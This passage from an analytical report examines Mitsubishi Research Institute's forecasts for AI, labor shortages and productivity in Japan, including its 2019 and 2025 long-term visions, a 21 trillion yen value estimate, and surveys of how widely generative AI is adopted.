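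The forecasts differ partly because they are for different years, and a later year means more retirements but also more time for AI to spread. Growth assumptions also matter, because a larger economy needs more workers. But assumptions about AI probably matter most, since they alone change Hoshino's result by 29 million workers. The forecasts agree more on occupations, with MRI, METI and Hoshino all expecting a surplus of clerical workers.

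### What AI can do, and who uses it

MRI made its 2023 estimate before AI agents were in practical use. Daiwa Institute of Research (大和総研, 2026) dates their arrival to late 2024, with major companies launching products in 2025. By late 2026, agents could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The white paper also reports that AI's score on the University of Tokyo's science entrance exam rose from 374 to 504 in one year. MRI's figures of 4.6 million workers' labor and half of a systems analyst's hours now look too low as measures of what the technology could do.

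Survey estimates of how many Japanese companies use AI vary widely. The white paper puts the share at 9.2%, from 2023 data, against an average of 20.2% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also cites a 2026 survey by MIC in which 86.4% of companies used generative AI for at least one kind of work. The second figure is more recent, but it counts a company that uses AI only to draft a few emails the same as one that has reorganized its offices around it. In another 2026 survey, 59% of small and medium-sized companies had no plans to introduce AI or saw no need for it.

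The industries that most need workers also use generative AI least. Keisuke Kobayashi (小林啓介, 2026) reports in *生成AIは人手不足の打開策となるか*, a note from Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting, that about 40% of information and communications companies had adopted it in 2025, but far fewer companies in construction and transport had. Much of the work in those industries is physical and still needs people. Robots may eventually change this, and the government expects 10.5 trillion yen of public and private investment in AI for machines by fiscal 2040. But AI is likely to free up office workers well before it relieves the shortage in construction and transport. A mismatch between available workers and open jobs is therefore a safer forecast than a national shortage or surplus of workers.

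### A shared language for skills

MRI proposes helping people move between occupations by describing jobs and skills in the same terms everywhere. In 2018 it called for better public information about jobs as part of a cycle it named FLAP (find, learn, act, perform). It developed the idea in its 2023 study with Lightcast, an American company that collects online job advertisements and sorts the skills employers ask for. Santo argues that Japanese companies have never properly listed what their employees can do, so they cannot tell who should retrain or for what.

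MRI made six proposals in the study. It wanted better job advertisements, better methods for analyzing them, and closer links with job tag, the labor ministry's version of O\*NET. It also wanted universities to connect courses and degrees to the skills they teach, regions to use the information to attract workers, and companies to compare their own skill lists with the common one. A year later, MRI added a roadmap, *日本のジョブ型人事導入に向けたロードマップ* (2024), with separate advice for government, companies and industry groups.

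One item in the roadmap is for the government to promote the use of job information through private service providers. MRI is one such provider, and has offered its matching service, JOBMINEs, to recruitment agents since October 2021. The service uses lists of duties for about 300 occupations to describe a job seeker's experience and an employer's requirements. It then calculates how well the two fit and whether the person could switch to a different occupation. It also writes the job seeker's work history automatically. In December 2023 MRI began testing the service with Creek & River, an agency for film, games and other creative professionals.

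MRI's work on the chip industry suggests that matching workers to jobs by skill has limits. MRI calculated that hiring new graduates alone would leave 116,000 of the industry's jobs unfilled by 2035, and it simulated filling them with people from other industries who had similar skills. Production jobs remained the hardest to fill. Pay is another obstacle, and Santo acknowledged that graduates will keep leaving the regions while wages are so much higher in the big cities.

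Workers also need training. In Japanese manufacturing, 33% of people who use AI at work have been trained by their employer to use it, compared with 63% in the United States, according to the white paper. A shared language would make it easier to see which training is missing, but someone would still have to pay for the training. A shared language would help most if the numbers of jobs and workers were roughly equal, as METI expects. If MRI's latest estimate is right and Japan ends up with more workers than jobs, even perfect matching would leave some people without work.

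## What future with AI does it describe, and what does it recommend?

MRI describes a future in which AI makes people more productive and people stay in charge. It has published two long-term visions, one in 2019 for 2050 and one in 2025 for 2040. It recommends that Japan use far more AI, make it reliable enough to trust with real work, and build some of it domestically.

### The 2019 vision

MRI published its *Future Society Vision 2050* (未来社会構想2050) in October 2019. Yoko Takeda (武田洋子, 2020), in *「未来社会構想2050」の概要*, presented it to a government committee on land planning the following January. It begins with six world trends:

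- A digital economy grows quickly, with its own currencies and few physical limits.
- No country dominates. The United States, China and India together produce half of the world's GDP by 2050.
- Renewable energy and recycling make a low-carbon economy possible.
- Governments run existing services as cheaply as they can, but do more to write international rules and provide safety nets.
- Digital technology removes barriers of distance and language between communities, though online echo chambers may divide them.
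- Technology gives people more free time and longer healthy lives.

MRI then set out five points for Japan. The country should use its own strengths to help the world, create value by combining digital and physical technology, and organize its regions around medium-sized cities. People should be able to live by their own values, and taxes and social security should be designed for people living to 100.

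In Takeda's account, AI and robots matter mainly because they cut the cost of shops, cooking, driving, inns and care, though none of the six trends is specifically about AI. The share of household spending that goes on necessities therefore falls from 65% in 2015 to 50% in 2050. People then spend more on things they value for their own sake, such as a seat in a real stadium, or a human carer to talk to while a robot does the lifting. MRI expected people to pay for other people's time once machines had made most other things cheap. It estimated that retail would lose 13 trillion yen of value added between 2017 and 2050, and that personal services such as health and hobbies would gain the same amount.

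MRI was less optimistic about public finances. It expected better medical technology to add 6.9 years of healthy life by 2050, but also to raise publicly funded medical spending from 16 trillion yen in 2015 to 55 trillion, compared with 42 trillion on existing trends.

The vision mixes forecasts, scenarios and goals. Mitsubishi Research Institute explained in later slides that it first estimated the trends, then drew the five points from them, and finally depicted the Japan it wanted. The trends are forecasts without probabilities, and the five points are goals. The vision also includes a warning scenario in which a "passive" Japan falls behind in digital technology and people gain free time but do not use it to retrain.

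Some of the forecasts are based on what people said they wanted. In July 2019, MRI surveyed 5,000 people about how they would like to live once digital technology had advanced. They wanted to cut work and commuting from 7.0 hours a day to 5.5. MRI also asked whether they would shop, work and handle money in digital or physical space, and used the answers to forecast that 50 to 70% of economic activity would use digital space in 2050. People's preferences in 2019 are weak evidence of how the economy will work in 2050.

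### Five products, seven years on

In December 2019, two months after the vision came out, Kazuo Hiyane (比屋根一雄), then head of the AI innovation office at Mitsubishi Research Institute, made a forecast that is easier to check. He told a symposium on low-carbon society that five AI products would have a disruptive effect. None was yet truly practical, but he expected them to become so within five to ten years, between December 2024 and December 2029.

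| Product | What Hiyane expected from it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Automation of on-site work | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some American cities; Japan has allowed driverless services since 2023, mostly on set routes |
| Robot hands | Automation of on-site work | Useful for narrow jobs in factories and warehouses; more general robots are mostly in trials |
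| AI agents | An end to one side of a deal knowing more than the other | In practical use, with abilities well beyond those he described |
| Smart glasses | An end to barriers of place | On sale, but few people do their jobs through them |
| Machine translation | An end to barriers of language | In everyday use |

AI agents and machine translation have clearly arrived, and self-driving cars have arrived in some places. Hiyane imagined an agent that people could casually ask for advice, such as what a used product was worth. Daiwa Institute of Research now describes agents that search for goods, compare them, buy and pay for them, and manage the delivery. It expects these agents to spread into saving, borrowing and insurance.

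Physical AI, such as robots, lags behind AI agents. Miho Tanabe's *Social Implementation of AI and Accelerating Infrastructure Investment* (2026) reports that trials of both intensified during 2025. By August 2026, Daiwa Institute of Research was describing agents as already spreading and physical AI as something to hope for.

Hiyane's forecast looks good so far, since the software arrived on time and the machines still may. But he did not define "practical", which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. He also treated agents and translation as separate products, when large language models ended up providing both.

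### The 2025 vision

MRI produced another study for its 50th anniversary in 2020, which it later summarized as describing a future in which technologies extend human abilities and communities connect people. In May 2025 it revised its 2019 vision, moving the target year from 2050 to 2040.

Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) reduced its six trends to three, citing the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, faster decarbonization, the arrival of generative AI, and rich countries' turn to protectionism. AI now appears by name in one of the three trends. The other two are an unstable international order and the move to a low-carbon, circular economy. Japan's older problems, such as aging, weak regions and public debt, remained. MRI also estimated that Japan's economy would slip to fifth place in the world by 2040.

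It makes three recommendations. The first is for every worker to treat AI as a partner, which would raise productivity, improve working conditions and overcome the labor shortage. But MRI later projected a labor surplus in 2040, which would leave no shortage to overcome, at least for the country as a whole. Higher productivity would still be worth having, but the harder problem would be sharing the gains with people who don't have enough work.

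MRI's second recommendation is to raise Japan's "digital self-sufficiency". The country would concentrate investment in industries where it is already strong, combine them with digital technology, and develop its own digital industry in selected fields. This is more realistic than replacing all foreign technology because it is narrower.

The remaining recommendation is to make public services much more productive, above all medicine, care and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) reports figures that officials showed the government's AI panel in October 2026. Only 8.9% of workers in medicine, care and welfare said their workplace was using or testing generative AI, the lowest share of the nine industries listed. The officials also gave examples of what they wanted by 2030, including AI that drafts nursing records and referral letters, and a system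 in which people receive the benefits they are entitled to without having to apply.

MRI acknowledges that changes on this scale could weaken society, and it also recommends reforms to local communities and public finances. These would help sustain towns and public budgets, but it is less clear that they would help people who lose their jobs to AI.

MRI argues that other countries trust Japan for its fair diplomacy, safe society and good products, and that Japan should reform while that trust lasts. Takeda had told the land-planning committee in January 2020 that this was the last chance to choose Japan's future, but such deadlines are best read as encouragement to act.

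### AI that outperforms people

In announcing its 2025 vision, MRI says that AI will raise productivity dramatically and that risks will also emerge, but it names none of them. It mentions neither AI that outperforms people at most work nor people losing control of AI, although either would upset a plan in which AI is a human worker's partner. The subtitle describes a future opened up by co-creation (共創) with AI, but MRI most needed to discuss the possibility of competition with AI.

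日本時事新聞 reports that the Japanese government has set up a working group on the risk that powerful AI could threaten people's lives through misuse or unexpected behavior. The group's agenda includes amending the AI law.

Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) has begun to consider bad outcomes in its work for others. In March 2026, one of its group leaders proposed a method to a MIC study group on how people should relate to digital technology. Members would write science fiction to imagine 2050 in detail, including bad outcomes, and then work back to the relationship they wanted. The group leader noted that values can change surprisingly fast, giving the example of people asking AI for advice about love. The method can bring up possibilities that a trend line would miss. But a story doesn't show how likely its events are, and the plan allowed only about three hours for the main workshop.

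MRI's commercial work on AI agents is more developed. In March 2025, it began helping companies set up an "intelligence platform", in which agents gather information, analyze changes in the business environment and estimate how they will affect the company. In July 2026, it announced an addition that automatically assesses how outside events would affect a company's supply chain and suggests responses. Consultancy analysts have traditionally done much of this by hand. MRI is therefore automating work close to its own, and its visions would be more useful if they drew on that experience to describe how such work could change by 2040.

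### The 21 trillion yen estimate

Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) made its most specific argument for using more AI in August 2024. It announced that making generative AI reliable would create about 21 trillion yen of added value in Japan, or about 3.5% of the country's GDP, then around 600 trillion yen.

The estimate begins with a June 2024 survey of about 10,000 workers in five industries: manufacturing, information and communications, wholesale and retail, medicine and welfare, and education. More than 50% wanted to use generative AI at work, but only 14.6% used it. Workers said this was mainly because their employers had not prepared for it, for example by providing rules and support, and because they doubted its reliability, a concern for more than 60%. MRI includes accuracy, safety, security and accountability in reliability. It expected employers to provide the rules and support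 eventually, which would leave reliability as the largest obstacle.

MRI then used its own model to estimate how much value the five industries would gain if both obstacles went away. It treated the added value as equivalent to a rise in productivity. Accuracy alone accounted for about 6 trillion yen of the estimated gain, because workers could hand whole tasks to an accurate AI and only supervise, instead of using it to try out ideas or do preparatory work.

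There are several reasons to treat the total with caution:

- The headline credits all 21 trillion yen to reliability, but MRI's explanation says the gain comes from reliability on top of better preparation by employers. Some of the money may belong to the preparation.
- MRI gives its survey as the source for its chart of the gains, so the result depends on workers' answers about a technology that most of them did not use.
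- A rise in productivity adds value only if the time saved goes into something useful. A nurse who spends less time on records can see more patients, but a hospital's income depends partly on fees that the government sets.
- The announcement does not say by what year the gain would arrive, or what it would cost to make AI reliable and check its work.

The size of MRI's figure is still plausible. Daiwa Institute of Research estimates that generative AI will add 0.5 percentage points a year to Japanese labor productivity growth over the next decade. If people work the same hours, this compounds to about 5%, or 30 trillion yen in an economy of 600 trillion. Daiwa's figure covers all industries and MRI's only five, so the two are roughly in line. Daiwa's estimate rises to 0.9 points with physical AI included, and to 1.5 with faster adoption.

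An older estimate shows how wide the uncertainty can be. In April 2016, as secretariat of an MIC conference on networked AI, Mitsubishi Research Institute calculated that such systems would add 121 trillion yen to Japan's output by 2045. It interviewed at least five experts on each industry and averaged their answers. It also published the results from the lowest and highest answers, 44 trillion and 188 trillion yen. The 2024 headline would have been more informative with a similar range, though less striking.

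### Tenant farmers who make money

MRI drew three recommendations from the 2024 work. Japan should use large foreign AI models and earn money from the industries that apply them, which MRI calls becoming "tenant farmers who can make money". Japan should also develop reliable, low-energy AI of its own, and create the conditions for companies to use generative AI properly.

MRI's comparison of Japan to a tenant farmer is unusually frank for a policy proposal. MRI accepts that Japan will not own the largest models and advises it to build something profitable on them anyway. The weakness of this position is that the models' owners can raise prices or withdraw access. MRI's call for home-grown AI partly addresses that risk, and by May 2025, when it called for digital self-sufficiency, it was putting more weight on reducing Japan's dependence.

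The emphasis on saving energy comes from a companion report. Mitsubishi Research Institute calculated that the spread of generative AI and the growth of the models could raise Japan's total computing in 2040 to 100,000 times its 2020 level or more. This is an upper estimate, and it refers to calculations performed, not electricity used. The institute recommended better chips and, where they are good enough, smaller and more efficient models.

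To make AI's reliability visible, MRI called for checks by the company that provides the AI, the company that uses it, and an independent body that could certify it. It also said certification should not overburden small firms. As secretariat of Japan AISI's working group, MRI later helped organize the kind of work it had publicly called for.

Mitsubishi Research Institute also sold a service meant to remove more or less the same two obstacles that the report describes. In July 2024, a month before the report, it had expanded Lala-Sapo (ララサポ), which helps companies introduce generative AI safely and quickly.

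### How many people use AI now

The 14.6% figure is out of date, though no later survey repeats MRI's question exactly.

| Who ran it, and when | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, June 2024 | About 10,000 workers in five industries | People who use generative AI at work | 14.6% |
| InfoCom Research, July 2025 | 96,156 workers | People whose workplace uses or is testing it | 8.9% (medicine and care) to 46.8% (information and communications) |
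| MIC, January–February 2026 | 1,236 people aged 15 to 69 | People who have ever used it, at work or elsewhere | 58.8% |
| MIC, January–February 2026 | Managers at companies | Companies that use it for at least one kind of work | 86.4% |

Use of generative AI has grown quickly. The share of people who had ever used it rose from 9.1% in MIC's survey for fiscal 2023 to 26.7% a year later, according to Keguan Japan's *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026). The latest increase is partly due to the survey adding teenagers, without whom the share is 52.2%. Use among companies rose from 55.2% to 86.4% in a year, as MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026) reports.

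MIC's 2026 white paper on information and communications found that 68.9% of respondents in Japan worked for firms with a policy of using generative AI, compared with 82.8% in the United States, 82.2% in Germany and 95.4% in China. The figure for Japan overstates how common such policies are because, according to MIC's survey notes, respondents worked for firms with at least 10 employees that had already started to digitalize by 2025. This leaves out the firms most likely to be doing nothing with AI.

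This growth came before Japan had the independent certification MRI recommended. Worries about reliability may therefore have held people back less than they told MRI, or the models may have improved enough to reassure them. Perhaps most people still use AI only for small tasks, in which case the larger gains MRI described from handing over whole jobs are yet to come.

### Wanting a tool and welcoming a technology

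In January 2025, MRI and its subsidiary DCS also surveyed 1,000 employees who worked on digital transformation (DX) at companies with annual sales of at least 10 billion yen, asking about the use of generative AI and hopes for AI agents (Mitsubishi Research Institute, *日本企業のDX推進状況調査結果【2025年度速報版】を公表*, 2025). The follow-up report, Mitsubishi Research Institute's *日本企業のDX推進状況調査結果【2025年度詳細版】を公表* (2025), urges companies to shift to "AI first". It found that companies that had transformed their business were getting the results they expected, while those that had only digitalized existing processes saw limited gains. However, respondents were judging their own projects, and successful companies may simply have more money for transformation.

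MIC's surveys are a separate series and are not necessarily run by MRI. *デジタルテクノロジーの高度化とその活用に関する調査研究の請負* (2024) shows that another consultancy, NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting, was the contractor for the 2024 round.

The polling company Ipsos gives a gloomier picture of public opinion than MRI does. For its 2024 study, it interviewed more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, published in March 2026, calls the Japanese answers strikingly pessimistic. They were similar to those in several Western countries, much less optimistic than those elsewhere in Asia, and slightly more optimistic than in 2022. Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their own lives or society in the next three to five years.

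The Ipsos result is compatible with MRI's finding that most workers want to use generative AI, because someone can want help with a report and still expect AI to be bad for the job market. The surveys also covered different people, since MRI questioned workers in five industries and Ipsos questioned the general public.

The difference matters for MRI's recommendations because MRI treats reluctance mainly as a problem of reliability and preparation. Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests three other causes: pessimism about the economy, low trust in government and business, and lack of experience with AI. It admits that lack of experience could also be a result of pessimism, since pessimists have less reason to try AI. In an earlier MIC survey, around 40% of non-users said they had no need for AI, and a similar share did not know how to use it. Certification could reassure a company worried about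 wrong answers, but it would do much less for people who see no use for AI or distrust the institutions promoting it.
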